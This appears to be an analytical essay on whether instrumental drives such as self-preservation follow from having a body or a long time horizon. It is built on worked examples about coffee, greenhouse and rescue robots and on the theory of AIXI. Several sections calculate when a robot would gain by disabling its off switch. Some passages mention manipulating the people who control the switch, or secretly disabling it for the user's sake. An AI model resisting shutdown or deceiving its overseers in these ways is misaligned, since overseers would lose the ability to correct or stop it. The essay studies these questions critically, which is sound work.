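# Do instrumental drives follow from having a body or a long time horizon?

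## What does it mean to say that instrumental drives are inevitable?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost any other goal. For example, a machine that plays chess and a machine that grows tomatoes each get more done if nobody switches them off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form between 2007 and 2012, and it has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity.

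Some versions go further and hold that these tendencies must appear in every agent of a certain kind, such as every agent with a physical body or every agent that plans far ahead. This inevitability claim is much harder to establish than the claim that the tendencies are common. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because several of the key words have more than one meaning.

### Agents, goals and rewards

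In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. This report uses "agent" in roughly that sense, which includes a chess program that picks the move most likely to win but excludes a chess clock.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For a chess program, winning is a final goal and controlling the centre of the board is an instrumental one. An instrumental drive is a standing tendency, such as self-preservation or resource acquisition, that supposedly arises because it serves most final goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge.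 People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would call that a psychological drive.

Much of the formal work comes from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system with numerical feedback. A reward is one such number: 1 for a won game, say, and 0 for any other result. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation; "when in check, move the king" would be a fragment of a (bad) one. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay, so that a stream of rewards is worth

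r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent with a discount factor γ near 1 is far-sighted. With γ = 0.9, an agent values a reward ten steps away at about 35 per cent of the same reward now, and one a hundred steps away at almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the figures are about 90 and 37 per cent.

An agent's final goals can differ from what it was rewarded for. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

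### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Omohundro opened the 2008 lecture by arguing that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. A robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so it will give a very low score to any action that allows this to happen, and will act to prevent it. The argument about resources is similar, since more space, time, matter and free energy help with "almost all goals". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes what this could mean for chess. The robot could use more computing power, and money for books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

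*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, says in its abstract that drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". On its own, that phrase claims the drives are inevitable, but the next sentence defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which makes them defaults. The 2013 version says the system will act on its drives "unless something explicitly contradicts them". On that wording, a tendency may remain but be held in check after the designers have counteracted it, whereas on the earlier wording they have removed it.

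The phrase "of any design" also depends on Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will converge on a single architecture, the expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Omohundro argues that other agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning time and energy. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws. Bostrom is less sure that this incentive is general, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who exploits its inconsistencies has little to gain from removing them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation for the sake of the analysis while doubting the arguments that optimisation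 must produce it.

Even a maximiser's behaviour depends on what is in its utility function. Omohundro explains that the chess robot turns violent because nothing in its utility function counts against murder, and the proposed remedy is to add terms that do. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the whole argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, you should try to stay on. Either condition can be false, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

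Bostrom's statement is more guarded, though not uniformly. Bostrom introduces the thesis as the idea that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue certain instrumental goals. The formal version a few lines later says that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them, because attaining them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. The argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and it concludes that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. Bostrom does argue that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to acquire resources without limit for an extremely wide range of goals. But agents that can't easily acquire or use resources, or that have equally powerful competitors, may often find the investment not worthwhile.

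Later summaries tend to drop these conditions. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the thesis as used in scenarios of AI catastrophe is that power, resources and self-preservation are useful "whatever your goal is", so superintelligent agents will do everything they can to secure them.

### From useful to inevitable

Four different claims about survival are in circulation:

1. Usefulness: survival would help with most final goals.
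2. Reason: a given agent has some reason to seek survival.
3. Tendency: most agents will seek survival.
4. Inevitability: every agent must seek survival.

Take a computer that runs a greenhouse and whose final goal is a good tomato harvest in August. "Survival" here means staying switched on.

The usefulness claim is easy to accept. Tarsney's reason for it is that an agent that no longer exists can do nothing further, whereas one that survives can usually get the same result by sitting idle, and has other options besides. But this is a generalisation over goals and situations, so it does not settle whether the greenhouse computer will try to stay on in June. Suppose the grower is about to replace it with a better model. Staying on would then make a good harvest less likely, so the goal gives the computer no reason to do it. Or suppose no replacement is coming, but the computer has no self-model,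 meaning no representation of itself as a thing that someone could damage or stop. Its survival would still be useful for the harvest, but that fact could not influence what the computer does.

If the computer has a self-model and its replacement is cancelled, it has a reason to stay on. It may not act on that reason, because it may have other goals, such as obeying the grower or saving electricity. Thorstad makes this objection to Bostrom's formulation, which conflates what would help agents achieve their goals with what they will pursue. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Thorstad (2026) argues more precisely in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that predicting an agent will preserve itself requires showing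 that survival serves its whole set of goals, given how the agent balances them, and not just one of them. I find no answer to this objection in Omohundro's example of a chess robot, because the robot has only one goal.

"Most agents" also needs a definition. Tarsney defines it by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence, in which such an agent is at least as likely to take the convergent option as the alternative, more likely to take it, or certain to take it (probability 1). Even the strongest grade concerns goals drawn at random, which is not how engineers choose them.

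Showing that every agent has instrumental drives takes a different kind of argument from showing that most do, because a single possible exception refutes a claim about every agent. A greenhouse computer whose only goal was to use as little electricity as possible would have no evident reason to stay on. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists similar cases under "Pathological Cases", including an AI that destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goals can take control, and describes them as rarer. That is a fair defence of the claim that agents tend to have these drives, but it doesn't support the claim that the drives are inevitable. Anyone who says that a body or a long horizon makes them inevitable has to show that agents with that feature cannot be exceptions.

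Philosophers made claims of this strength long before computers. Spinoza held in the *Ethics* (1677) that each thing, so far as it can, strives to persist in its being. He derived this from the nature of things in general, without appealing to goals that survival might serve. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), attributed to all mankind a restless desire of "power after power". His explanation, that people cannot secure what they already have without acquiring more, is closer to the modern one.

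The four claims also don't specify how strongly an agent seeks survival. A greenhouse computer is seeking survival whether it messages the grower to ask to stay on until August or locks the grower out. Thorstad therefore separates the claim that many agents will pursue power from the claim that they will pursue it enough to permanently disempower humanity, which does not follow from the first.

An agent may also seek survival without valuing it for its own sake. Bostrom notes that humans often seem to place some final value on staying alive, while designers could build an artificial agent that places none on it and still has instrumental reasons to survive. Either motive can produce shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays an agent's shutdown, whatever the cause. The difference matters when survival stops being useful. Once the tomatoes are in, a computer that valued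 staying on only for the harvest has no further reason to resist being switched off, while one that valued staying on for its own sake has as much reason as before.

### Two senses of having a body

In the weak sense, an agent is embodied if it runs on hardware and acts through it. Every working AI system meets this condition, including a chatbot in a data centre. In the strong sense, an agent is embodied if its body must keep rebuilding itself to exist, as an organism's must. Antikythera's *Survival* describes life as self-construction behind a protective boundary that can never close completely, because computation requires energy and construction requires matter. A bacterium that stops taking in energy and matter falls apart, whereas a server that loses power stays intact, and a technician can restart it a week later.

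An argument for inevitability can depend on an unnoticed shift between the weak and strong senses of "body." "Every agent has a body" is true in the weak sense, and "a body has to maintain itself" is plausible in the strong one. These claims don't together show that every agent has to maintain itself, because they use "body" in different senses. An ordinary robot has a body only in the weak sense, since its arms and wheels can break but people usually repair them.

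An agent's survival also may not require bodily integrity, meaning a whole and undamaged body. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so preserving one particular physical object need not matter much to them. They would still have reason to preserve their goals.

### Three senses of a time horizon

Goals differ in how far they extend into the future. The greenhouse computer's goal extends to August, while a chess program's ends with the game.

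The agent's planning horizon, meaning how far into the future it weighs consequences, is a separate matter. If the greenhouse computer considers only the next 24 hours, it has a one-day planning horizon no matter how far off the harvest is, and it will not take into account a shutdown scheduled for next week. A discount factor well below 1 has a similar effect, but it reduces the weight of distant consequences gradually instead of cutting them off.

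Evaluators of AI systems use "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that a system can complete. The best-known figures come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take over a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success varies with that length, and find the length at which the chance reaches a threshold such as 50 per cent. At that threshold, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. In a clarification published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors writes that the time horizon is measured in human labour and is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

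The same author reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. This is a striking rise in ability, but it does not measure how far ahead the models' goals reach or how much weight they give to the distant future. A model could finish a week's worth of expert work and have no goals for what happens after it hands the work over. Training on longer tasks may also produce agents with longer-reaching goals, but the task-length figures alone cannot show whether training has this effect.

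## What must be true before a goal gives an agent a reason to survive?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the case for self-preservation in eight words: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The remark is true, and it sounds as though it applies to any machine with any task. But it concerns what a dead robot can't do, whereas the conclusion people draw from it concerns what a live robot will do. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

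1. The robot's goal is that its user gets a cup of coffee.
2. A robot that is off cannot fetch coffee.
3. So if someone switches the robot off now, the user is less likely to get coffee.
4. So the robot has a reason to stop the switch from working.
5. So the robot will stop the switch from working.

Each "so" hides something. The argument needs at least seven further premises, and each of them can fail:

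1. Success lies in the future. Once the cup is on the table, the robot loses nothing by going off.
2. The robot's own operation raises the chance of success. If the robot has already ordered from a café and a courier is on the way, the coffee will arrive whether the robot is on or off.
3. No substitute would do as well. The user may own a second robot, or be willing to walk to the kitchen.
4. The robot has a self-model. If its planner represents cups, doors and corridors but not its own power switch, it can't plan around the switch.
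5. The robot can affect its survival at an acceptable cost. It can't if the switch is in a locked room, and it gains nothing by cutting a cable that also powers the coffee machine.
6. The robot chooses by consequences. A robot that simply follows the rule "stop when told to stop" does not work out what stopping will do to the coffee.
7. No other goal outweighs this one. A robot that wants the user to have coffee, but wants even more to do as the user says, will stop.

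As with the greenhouse computer, some of these failures remove the robot's reason to stay on, while others only prevent it from acting on that reason.

Running on hardware guarantees none of the seven conditions. A long horizon helps with one of them, because a distant goal remains unachieved for longer, but it also leaves more time for someone to build a substitute for the agent.

### A robot on standby

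Suppose the robot gets coffee to its user with probability 0.95 if it stays on. The user is about to switch it off, and the robot can disable the switch. Doing this takes time and effort, which the robot counts as a 0.02 loss of probability. Nobody else can fetch coffee, so if the robot leaves the switch alone, the chance of coffee is 0. Disabling the switch is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so the robot has a strong reason to resist.

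In a variation of this case, a second robot takes over if the first is switched off, and it succeeds with probability 0.94. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.94, while disabling it is still worth 0.93. The first robot therefore no longer has an overall reason to resist, although the robot, its goal and its switch are the same as before. It would still do slightly better by staying on if disabling the switch carried no penalty, but the gain of 0.01 is smaller than the penalty of 0.02.

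The user might also never reach for the switch. Let s be the probability that the user will switch the robot off unless it acts first. Write p_on and p_off for the chances of coffee with the robot on and off, and c for the cost of disabling the switch. Disabling it pays when

s × (p_on − p_off) > c.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No standby robot, shutdown certain | 0 | 0.93 |
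| No standby robot, 10 per cent chance of shutdown | 0.855 | 0.93 |
| Standby robot, shutdown certain | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Standby robot, 10 per cent chance of shutdown | 0.949 | 0.93 |

Without a standby robot, disabling the switch is worthwhile once the chance of shutdown exceeds about 2.1 per cent. A single-minded and irreplaceable robot would therefore tamper with its switch even when shutdown is very unlikely, and people who worry about instrumental drives are right to find this disturbing. With the standby robot, tampering is never worthwhile, even when shutdown is certain.

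Much depends on how the designers word the goal. If the final goal is that the user has coffee, the second robot's coffee is nearly as good as the first's. If the goal is that the first robot delivers the coffee, the second robot's coffee has no value, so p_off goes back to 0 and the first robot again has a reason to resist.

### A reason that follows by definition

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) aims to show that an agent's reason to avoid interference does not depend on what its goal is. Clark calls people's standing power to stop or redirect an AI system a veto, and argues that for a wide class of goals this veto always imposes a discount equal to the probability that someone uses it multiplied by what the agent expects to lose if they do. In the coffee example the discount is s × (p_on − p_off), where s is the probability of shutdown, and p_on and p_off are the chances of success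 if the agent is left on or shut down. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some time, shutting it down sooner lowers the chance of success "by entailment". Clark quotes Russell's coffee line as a short version of this requirement.

The logic is sound, and Clark concedes that the claim, with its conditions attached, is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition. Those conditions exclude goals that an agent can achieve by delegating, or by starting a process that no longer needs it. The claim applies only where intervention carries an expected loss, so it doesn't cover a robot with an equally good standby ready to replace it. It also applies only to agents that don't expect human intervention to reveal what the goal really is or catch mistakes in pursuing it. For example, a robot may do better with a working off switch if its user mostly presses it when the robot is about to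 pour coffee over a laptop.

So Clark does establish something about every agent of a certain kind, but the definition of that kind already includes several of the premises that the coffee argument left out. The result can't show how many agents fit the definition, or that having a body or planning far ahead makes an agent fit it.

The discount may also be tiny. For the standby robot with a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it is 0.001, which is greater than zero, as Clark requires, but far too small to be worth removing. Clark accepts that an agent has only a "regret" when no available action would reduce the veto at a net gain, and that even an incentive doesn't support a prediction unless its size is known. In Clark's accounting, an action that loses the agent c in value and works with probability q cannot bring a net gain once the discount falls below c/q. For a coffee robot whose tampering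 loses 0.02 and works half the time, the threshold is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

### From one goal to many

The coffee robot is easy to analyse because it cares about only one thing. An agent that cares about several things may not pursue everything that would help it achieve one of them. Thorstad calls the claim about what would be useful to agents Goal Realization and the claim about what they will pursue Goal Pursuit. He finds that many writers since Bostrom have assumed or argued that the first implies the second.

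Suppose the coffee robot also wants to leave its user's controls alone. If shutdown is certain and there is no standby robot, disabling the switch gains 0.93 of the value of a delivered coffee, so the robot will leave the switch alone only if it values doing so more than that. If the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent, the gain is only 0.93 − 0.855 = 0.075, and a much weaker preference is enough.

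Thorstad points out a further difficulty for arguments that a drive to survive would lead to human extinction. These arguments require agents that resist shutdown even when their continued operation would cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would itself frustrate many final goals. A coffee robot, for example, needs someone to drink the coffee. The agent would have to meet one of two conditions, neither of which follows from the usefulness of survival: it gives human welfare little or no weight, or it values some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping".

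Clark reasonably replies that not every decent goal will restrain an agent. A goal that requires human welfare rules out wiping out humanity, but it doesn't obviously rule out manipulating the few people who control the agent's off switch. Clark notes that these people are such a small part of the population that, on some theories of welfare, harming them barely affects the total. A robot devoted to its user's happiness might likewise secretly disable its off switch for the user's own good. This limits how reassuring Thorstad's argument can be, but it doesn't show that an agent will pursue survival whenever survival would be useful to it. Nothing in the idea of an agent rules out a goal that does apply to the switch, such as leaving the controls alone.

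### When resisting is the best option

Carlsmith (2025) reaches a similar view from the other side of the debate in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* Carlsmith's 2021 report was one of the main statements of the case that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. The later essay says that people often leave instrumental convergence "amorphous", as Carlsmith did in some earlier work. Carlsmith argues that one has to look at all of an AI system's motives and options together, not just at whether some part of what it wants gives it an incentive to seek power.

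Carlsmith groups the prerequisites under agency, motivation and incentives. The agency conditions are that the system's plans drive its behaviour, that it carries them through, and that it understands the world well enough to notice routes to power. The motivation conditions are that it cares at least a little about outcomes, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with a coding task due in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. The incentive condition is that going rogue is better than the best alternative by the system's own standards. Carlsmith expects AI developers to build agents that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, but finds the case for the incentive condition "much less clear".

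Carlsmith writes about power over people, which usually takes longer to get than another hour of running. Most of his conditions also apply to survival, and they add two requirements to the coffee argument. The robot has to think of disabling the switch, since a planner may never consider an option it would have liked. And if it plans today to disable the switch tomorrow, it has to carry out that plan when the time comes.

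In assessing an agent's incentives, Carlsmith considers how much it values what success would bring, how much it objects to the steps along the way, how much it minds failing, and how satisfied it would be with the best option that involves no rogue behaviour. A standby robot changes the last of these. To see why failure matters too, suppose there is no standby and the user only wants the first robot off for a while, to mop the floor. If the robot complies, the user will restart it in time for coffee with probability 0.6. If it tampers with the switch, it will succeed with probability 0.5, and the user will never restart a robot caught tampering. Complying has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, while tampering has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.455. The robot should therefore let itself be switched off, even though nobody can replace it.

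Carlsmith also explains why the classic arguments could skip most of this. They tended to assume a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an agent has little to fear from failure and can choose a route that violates none of its scruples, so it would seek power even for a slight benefit. The same applies to the coffee robot. If staying on took no effort or resources, was certain to work and was compatible with everything else it wanted, the robot would do it for a gain of 0.01. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligence could have such an advantage over the rest of civilisation, especially if AI capabilities rise very fast. But he considers it far from obvious, because many somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to secure computers and watch the stronger one. The classic arguments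 therefore depend on an assumption about the agent's circumstances as well as its goals.

A system without a good reason to resist may still misbehave. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a hack serves a larger plan, and so carry out dangerous steps in a plan with no plausible chance of success. That would be a serious problem, but we could not predict it from Russell's coffee argument, which explains resistance by its usefulness.

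### Objections to the reasoning itself

In the coffee calculation, an action serves a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. This requires a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin shows in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the obvious baselines fail. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never serve a goal, yet it is the right course for a job applicant who will get the post unless they pester the committee. The other obvious baseline is not doing the action in question. Suppose an applicant can secure the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if they don't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees the job, but it doesn't count as serving the applicant's goal because their chances would be just as good without it.

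Sharadin argues that an action serves a goal only compared with a specific alternative. On this view, many claims that sound alarming are harmless. For almost any goal a man called Brett might have, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but that is a reason to avoid him only if those are his only options. Similarly, nearly any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but agents will seldom face that choice. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin does not address how strong these reasons are when they exist.

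The best reply is that a shutdown often makes clear which options to compare. When the user's hand is on the switch, the robot can go off or try to stay on, and if there is no standby robot, the chance of coffee differs greatly between the two. This makes survival a harder case for Sharadin than resources. But the robot may have other choices. Disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee by 0.95 compared with complying, but may not raise it at all compared with asking the user to wait five minutes, if the user is reasonable. So a robot can have a good reason to stay on without having a reason to disable the switch.

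*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes a related claim, that rational agents will preserve their goals. This matters here because a goal gives an agent a reason to survive only as long as the agent keeps the goal. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Convergence arguments rely only on means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality when it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping the goal does not violate means-rationality at any point.

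The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a reading of the rational requirement on which someone who isn't taking the necessary means to an end can comply by intending the means, giving up the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. It adds that these do not seem equally rational. If the timing argument works for goals, it would seem to work for survival as well, since a robot that is off no longer has a goal it could fail to achieve.

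A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the best reply. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. If she knows this and decides not to press it, she makes her mistake when she decides, not on the second day when she no longer cares, because she still wants the wall blue and chooses something that will prevent it. Southan answers that an agent can foresee losing its goal and treat the failure as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer has that goal. Southan also stresses that the paper argues only that abandoning a goal would not be instrumentally irrational, and doesn't predict that AI systems will do so.

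Another participant in the discussion puts the disagreement in symbols. Let Vₜ(x) be the value that the agent, with the goals it has at time t, places on a state of the world x, and let xₜ be the state at that time. One kind of agent maximises the expected value of

V₀(x₀) + V₀(x₁) + V₀(x₂) + …

It judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Another kind maximises the expected value of

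V₀(x₀) + V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …

This agent judges each moment by the goal it will have then, and would readily exchange its goal for one that is trivially easy to satisfy. Southan, by contrast, doesn't assume that an agent seeks any kind of satisfaction.

The reply about Marian works for agents that judge the future by their present goals. The coffee robot is one of them, since its 0.95 is the chance that the user gets coffee, whether or not the robot still cares by then. But an agent can be good at choosing means without judging the future this way. The premise that an agent chooses by consequences must therefore also require it to rank later consequences by the goal it has now.

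Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues more broadly that writers have defined the thesis so vaguely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world, and that the definition is probably beyond repair. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Arepo argues, the thesis is a poor model of how AI systems behave. Arepo also considers it a sweeping prediction made before there was evidence, and says such predictions very rarely come true.

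But a loosely stated idea can still be coherent. The reference page *instrumental convergence* illustrates the core idea with a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that something had designed it for a purpose without knowing which one, because many purposes would call for such cables.

Once its premises are written out, the coffee argument also makes predictions that could turn out false. A robot that resists shutdown only for the sake of the coffee should resist less if it knows a second robot is on standby. If it resists just as hard, something else explains its resistance. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the thesis loses its generality, since nobody can apply it to a particular system without first checking which premises that system meets. Arepo has a stronger case against forecasts of AI takeover that skip this check.

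## Does a machine with a body have to protect it?

An argument similar to the coffee argument about off switches applies to hardware, which can burn, rust or break in a fall. An agent with a body achieves its goals by acting through that body. A damaged body acts less well, so the agent has a reason to keep it whole. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the central premise, that an agent damaged or destroyed by its environment will be less able to maximise its utility function.

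That is usually true, but it leaves open how much less able the agent will be. As a means to an end, a body is worth the difference between what the agent can expect to achieve with it and without it:

value of the body = V(with the body) − V(without the body)

As with the coffee robot and its standby, the second term need not be zero.

### What a rescue robot should pay for its body

A rescue robot can carry medicine through a burning corridor to a patient who needs it, but the heat will destroy the robot's body. Delivering the medicine is worth 100 on the scale the robot uses to compare outcomes. If the robot stays out, it will go on to later tasks, worth 60 in one version of the case and 150 in another. Its owners may also be able to supply a replacement body, which would subtract 20 from the total but let the later tasks go ahead as planned.

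| Later tasks | Replacement body | Cross the fire | Stay out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 100 | 60 | Cross |
| 60 | Costs 20 | 100 + 60 − 20 = 140 | 60 | Cross |
| 150 | None | 100 | 150 | Stay out |
| 150 | Costs 20 | 100 + 150 − 20 = 230 | 150 | Cross |

The robot refuses only when its later tasks are worth 150 and nobody can replace its body. Losing the body would then mean losing the value of all that later work, whereas a replacement would limit the loss to at most 20 in this example, however much work remained.

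The body has some value in all four cases, so the robot would always walk around a fire that had nothing useful behind it. An observer who saw it avoid damage on an ordinary day might conclude that it had a drive to protect itself. That would be a fair description of a tendency, but the robot will give up its body for anything worth more. It will also take risks with a body it would not give up outright. If the fire destroys the body only half the time and the medicine arrives either way, crossing is worth 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 175 even with no replacement, compared with 150 for not crossing.

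### Bodies, running processes and goals

A machine can lose either its body or its goal and keep the other. *Mortal Machines* (2025) examines what mortality could mean for a process that people can copy, pause, reset or erase, and the answer depends on what has to survive.

| Event | Body | Running process | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the robot and a new body loads its backup | Lost | Interrupted | Kept |
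| The program moves to another computer without stopping | Left behind | Continues | Kept |
| A technician switches the robot off for the weekend | Intact | Interrupted | Kept |
| Engineers retrain the robot to pursue something else | Intact | Interrupted | Lost |

Research on AI systems often concerns the last two columns. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, self-preservation includes anything an agent does to block, postpone or undo its own shutdown, replacement or retraining, or new limits on what it can do. These changes need not damage hardware. *SurvAIval* says the incentive for self-preservation comes from the agent's objective, "not from a survival instinct".

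An agent may have reason to protect its body only because the body holds data that hasn't been backed up. Suppose the rescue robot has mapped the building, and its later tasks are worth 150 with the map but only 60 without it. A new body still costs 20. If the map exists only in the robot's memory, crossing is worth 100 + 60 − 20 = 140, which is less than the 150 it gets by staying out. Once it has sent the map to its base, crossing is worth 100 + 150 − 20 = 230, so it should cross.

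In a fleet, the value of one body depends on the others. If five robots share the later tasks and any four could do them all, the agent loses nothing in later work if one robot is destroyed, but loses 150 if all five are. The agent's reason to protect hardware therefore applies to the fleet as a whole, and to any single robot only when there are none to spare. If one server steers all five, the server may be worth guarding even though each robot is expendable. A commenter on Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) makes the general point that an agent spread over several machines has no particular reason to mind losing some of them if the loss doesn't set back its goals.

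A machine can stay physically intact and still lose its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) examines agents that can rewrite themselves and finds that this ability is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

### AIXI and the anvil

So far the robot has known that fire destroys robots. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows that an agent can be extremely good at planning without knowing this about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action at step k, which in shortened form is

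aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every possible environment, each represented by a program q that would turn the agent's actions into the observations and rewards in question. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the horizon m. The alternating max and Σ signs mean that AIXI chooses the best action at each step, averaging over what the environment might do in response.

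No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so AIXI itself could never have a body. But a computable approximation such as AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, would be a physical object. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, predicted that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity.

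Each later "max" in AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will still be there to choose the best action. Nothing in the formula represents a future in which an anvil has crushed the computer running the agent. A longer horizon only adds more steps with the same assumption. Bensinger argues that AIXI could predict perfectly what a camera pointed at its memory chips would show and still not expect damage to the chips to affect its memories. An approximation of AIXI could therefore have a body and a very long planning horizon and still see no reason to protect the body.

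Much of *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue in which an imaginary defender proposes repairs. One is to punish the agent whenever it approaches something dangerous. But some dangers give no warning, and the agent would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is actually deadly. It might also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them. Another repair is to let AIXI consider programs that halt, to represent death. Bensinger replies that a program with an ending the agent has never observed is longer than one that continues as before, so AIXI gives it less weight.

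The defender has better options than these. According to the Alignment Forum page, some people argue that carefully redefining what AIXI does after it departs from its own policy could solve the problem in practice. Under this proposal, engineers would tamper harmlessly with the machine so that it discovers that its intended actions sometimes fail to happen. It could then learn to avoid events that would make such failures permanent, without ever believing that it is a computer. Another commenter on Bensinger's essay observes that small children would also injure or kill themselves if their parents did not watch them. The anvil problem still shows that a body and foresight are not enough to make an agent protect itself, because the agent also has to learn, or its designers have to build in, some connection between the body's condition and its own future actions. Given these replies, however,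 the problem doesn't prove that every AIXI-like machine would destroy itself.

AIXI's mathematics contains something that resembles mortality. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. If there are two possible observations and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, 0.2 is missing. One interpretation treats the missing 0.2 as a 20 per cent chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. Even on the first interpretation, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that whether the agent avoids death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative.

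### Putting the agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter his brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kinds of parts, with no fixed channels between her and the rest of it. She can therefore reason about herself, improve herself and be damaged. Embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy.

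"Embedded Agency," by Demski and Garrabrant, considers agents that can model themselves, which AIXI can't do, but it doesn't prove that embedded agents protect themselves. It presents a set of unsolved problems, some of which make self-preservation harder to define. For example, if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each might regard itself as controlling one body or both, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

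Self-knowledge can also lead an agent to choose badly. In one example, an agent that wants money can take either $5 or $10, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It may prove that if it takes $5 it gets $5, and that if it takes $10 it gets nothing, and so take the $5. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the second statement is true because the agent does not take the $10. An agent that reasoned this way about a fire could conclude that leaving a burning room was worthless.

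Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, test a more direct repair, in which AIXI explains its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They prove that even in a very simple world, where each signal the agent receives copies its last action, the modified agent never reliably learns this pattern for some sequences of actions chosen by an adversary. A standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter do not know how the agent would behave if it chose its own actions, and their results concern prediction, not whether the agent would protect itself.

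### Which agents protect their code?

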